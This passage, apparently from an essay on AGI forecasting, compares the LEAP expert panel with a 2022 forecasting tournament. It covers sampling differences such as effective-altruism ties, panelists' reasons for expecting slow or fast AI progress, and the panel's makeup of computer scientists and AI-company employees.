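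The 2022 tournament and LEAP also surveyed different experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, whereas only 12% of LEAP's experts, after weighting, have ties to the movement. If effective altruists tend to expect AGI early, a panel with fewer of them will give later dates, which would shrink the gap between experts and superforecasters even if no superforecaster changed her mind. The Richter-scale results avoid this problem because they follow the same people, but they cover only nine months and don't include date forecasts.

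Panelists' comments on their forecasts suggest that experience of AI doesn't settle disagreements about how fast it will progress. Murphy and colleagues quote one expert who thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five. Another called the progress over nearly the same period "qualitatively immense". Others who expected slow progress cited the supply of energy, the lack of good training data or the need for a fundamentally new kind of AI. One compared the economy to a shipping network, in which faster ships only make the Panama Canal a worse bottleneck.

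Most of these people had probably used a good model. LEAP's experts include 76 computer scientists and 76 employees of AI companies, and 20 of those employees worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when they joined the panel. Yet in the first waves, their forecasts did not differ systematically from the economists', and in 2026 the median AGI forecast for all experts was still 2050. Lack of use can't be why people like these put AGI more than 20 years away.
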